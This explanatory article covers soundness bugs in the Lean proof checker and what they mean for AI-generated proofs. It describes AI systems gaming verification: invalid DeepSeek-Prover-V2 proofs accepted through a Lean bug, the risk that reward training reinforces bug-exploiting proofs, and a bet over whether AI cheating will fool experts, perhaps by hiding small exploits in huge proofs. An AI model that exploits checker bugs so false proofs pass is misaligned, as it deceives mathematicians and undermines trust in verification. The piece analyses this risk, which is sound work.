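Lean also now comes with two kernels that have been proved correct. Breitner had just finished one of them, con-leche, when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, and mathematicians used con-leche to check it. People now have to trust the proof that con-leche is correct, and the definition of "correct" in that proof, instead of trusting con-leche directly. Both can be examined once and reused for every later theorem.

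### Proofs that are not built to exploit bugs

The episode changes very little for most people who use Lean. A mathematician writing ordinary source code would not have run into the Collatz bug, or into the three September bugs, which needed deliberately constructed input. On Xena, Buzzard writes that he thinks Lean code still provides important evidence once someone has tested it properly. He considers it too simple to say that Lean's soundness bug and AI systems' habit of cheating leave formal verification with little value.

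How much the bugs matter depends mostly on who submits the proofs. Suppose people submit 1,000 Lean files that they say settle famous problems. Ten are right, 989 contain honest mistakes and one exploits a kernel bug. A kernel that catches every honest mistake will accept 11 files, and one of those (9%) is false. Without the exploit, all the accepted files would be right.

It isn't clear whether AI-generated proofs are part of this problem. Rute warned in December 2025 that an AI system might exploit Lean's quirks, possibly even a true soundness bug, to make a bad proof look believable, though he added that this had been rare. A year later, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made it look as if agents did this unprompted.

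*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a bug outside the kernel in older versions of Lean let at least three invalid proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 count as correct. There is no evidence that the model was trying to cheat. But if developers reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, training could reinforce proofs that exploit the bug.

Less strict checks may be enough among people who trust each other. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for working with Lean proofs, acknowledges that the service's proof checker would accept a statement that a program had inserted without the kernel checking it. It says this doesn't happen among the cooperative users the service is for, and recommends a stricter checker for outside code.

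*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether a false proof will fool the experts. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing the proof. The flaw can be a misleading statement or a bug in Lean.

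Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and more AI cheating. Max, who works in cybersecurity and formal verification, thinks training on Lean proofs will produce models that cheat well enough to get past a quick expert review. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, thinks such tricks are fragile and experts have many ways to expose them. In the Collatz case, writing the bad definition out as ordinary source code produces an error. He is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since AI systems can now write far more code than anyone can read.

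The bet concerns proofs that experts study closely. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was sure to get that attention, yet nobody reported the underlying bug for three days. The same trick in a minor lemma might go unnoticed for much longer, unless whoever relied on the lemma checked its proof with several up-to-date kernels.
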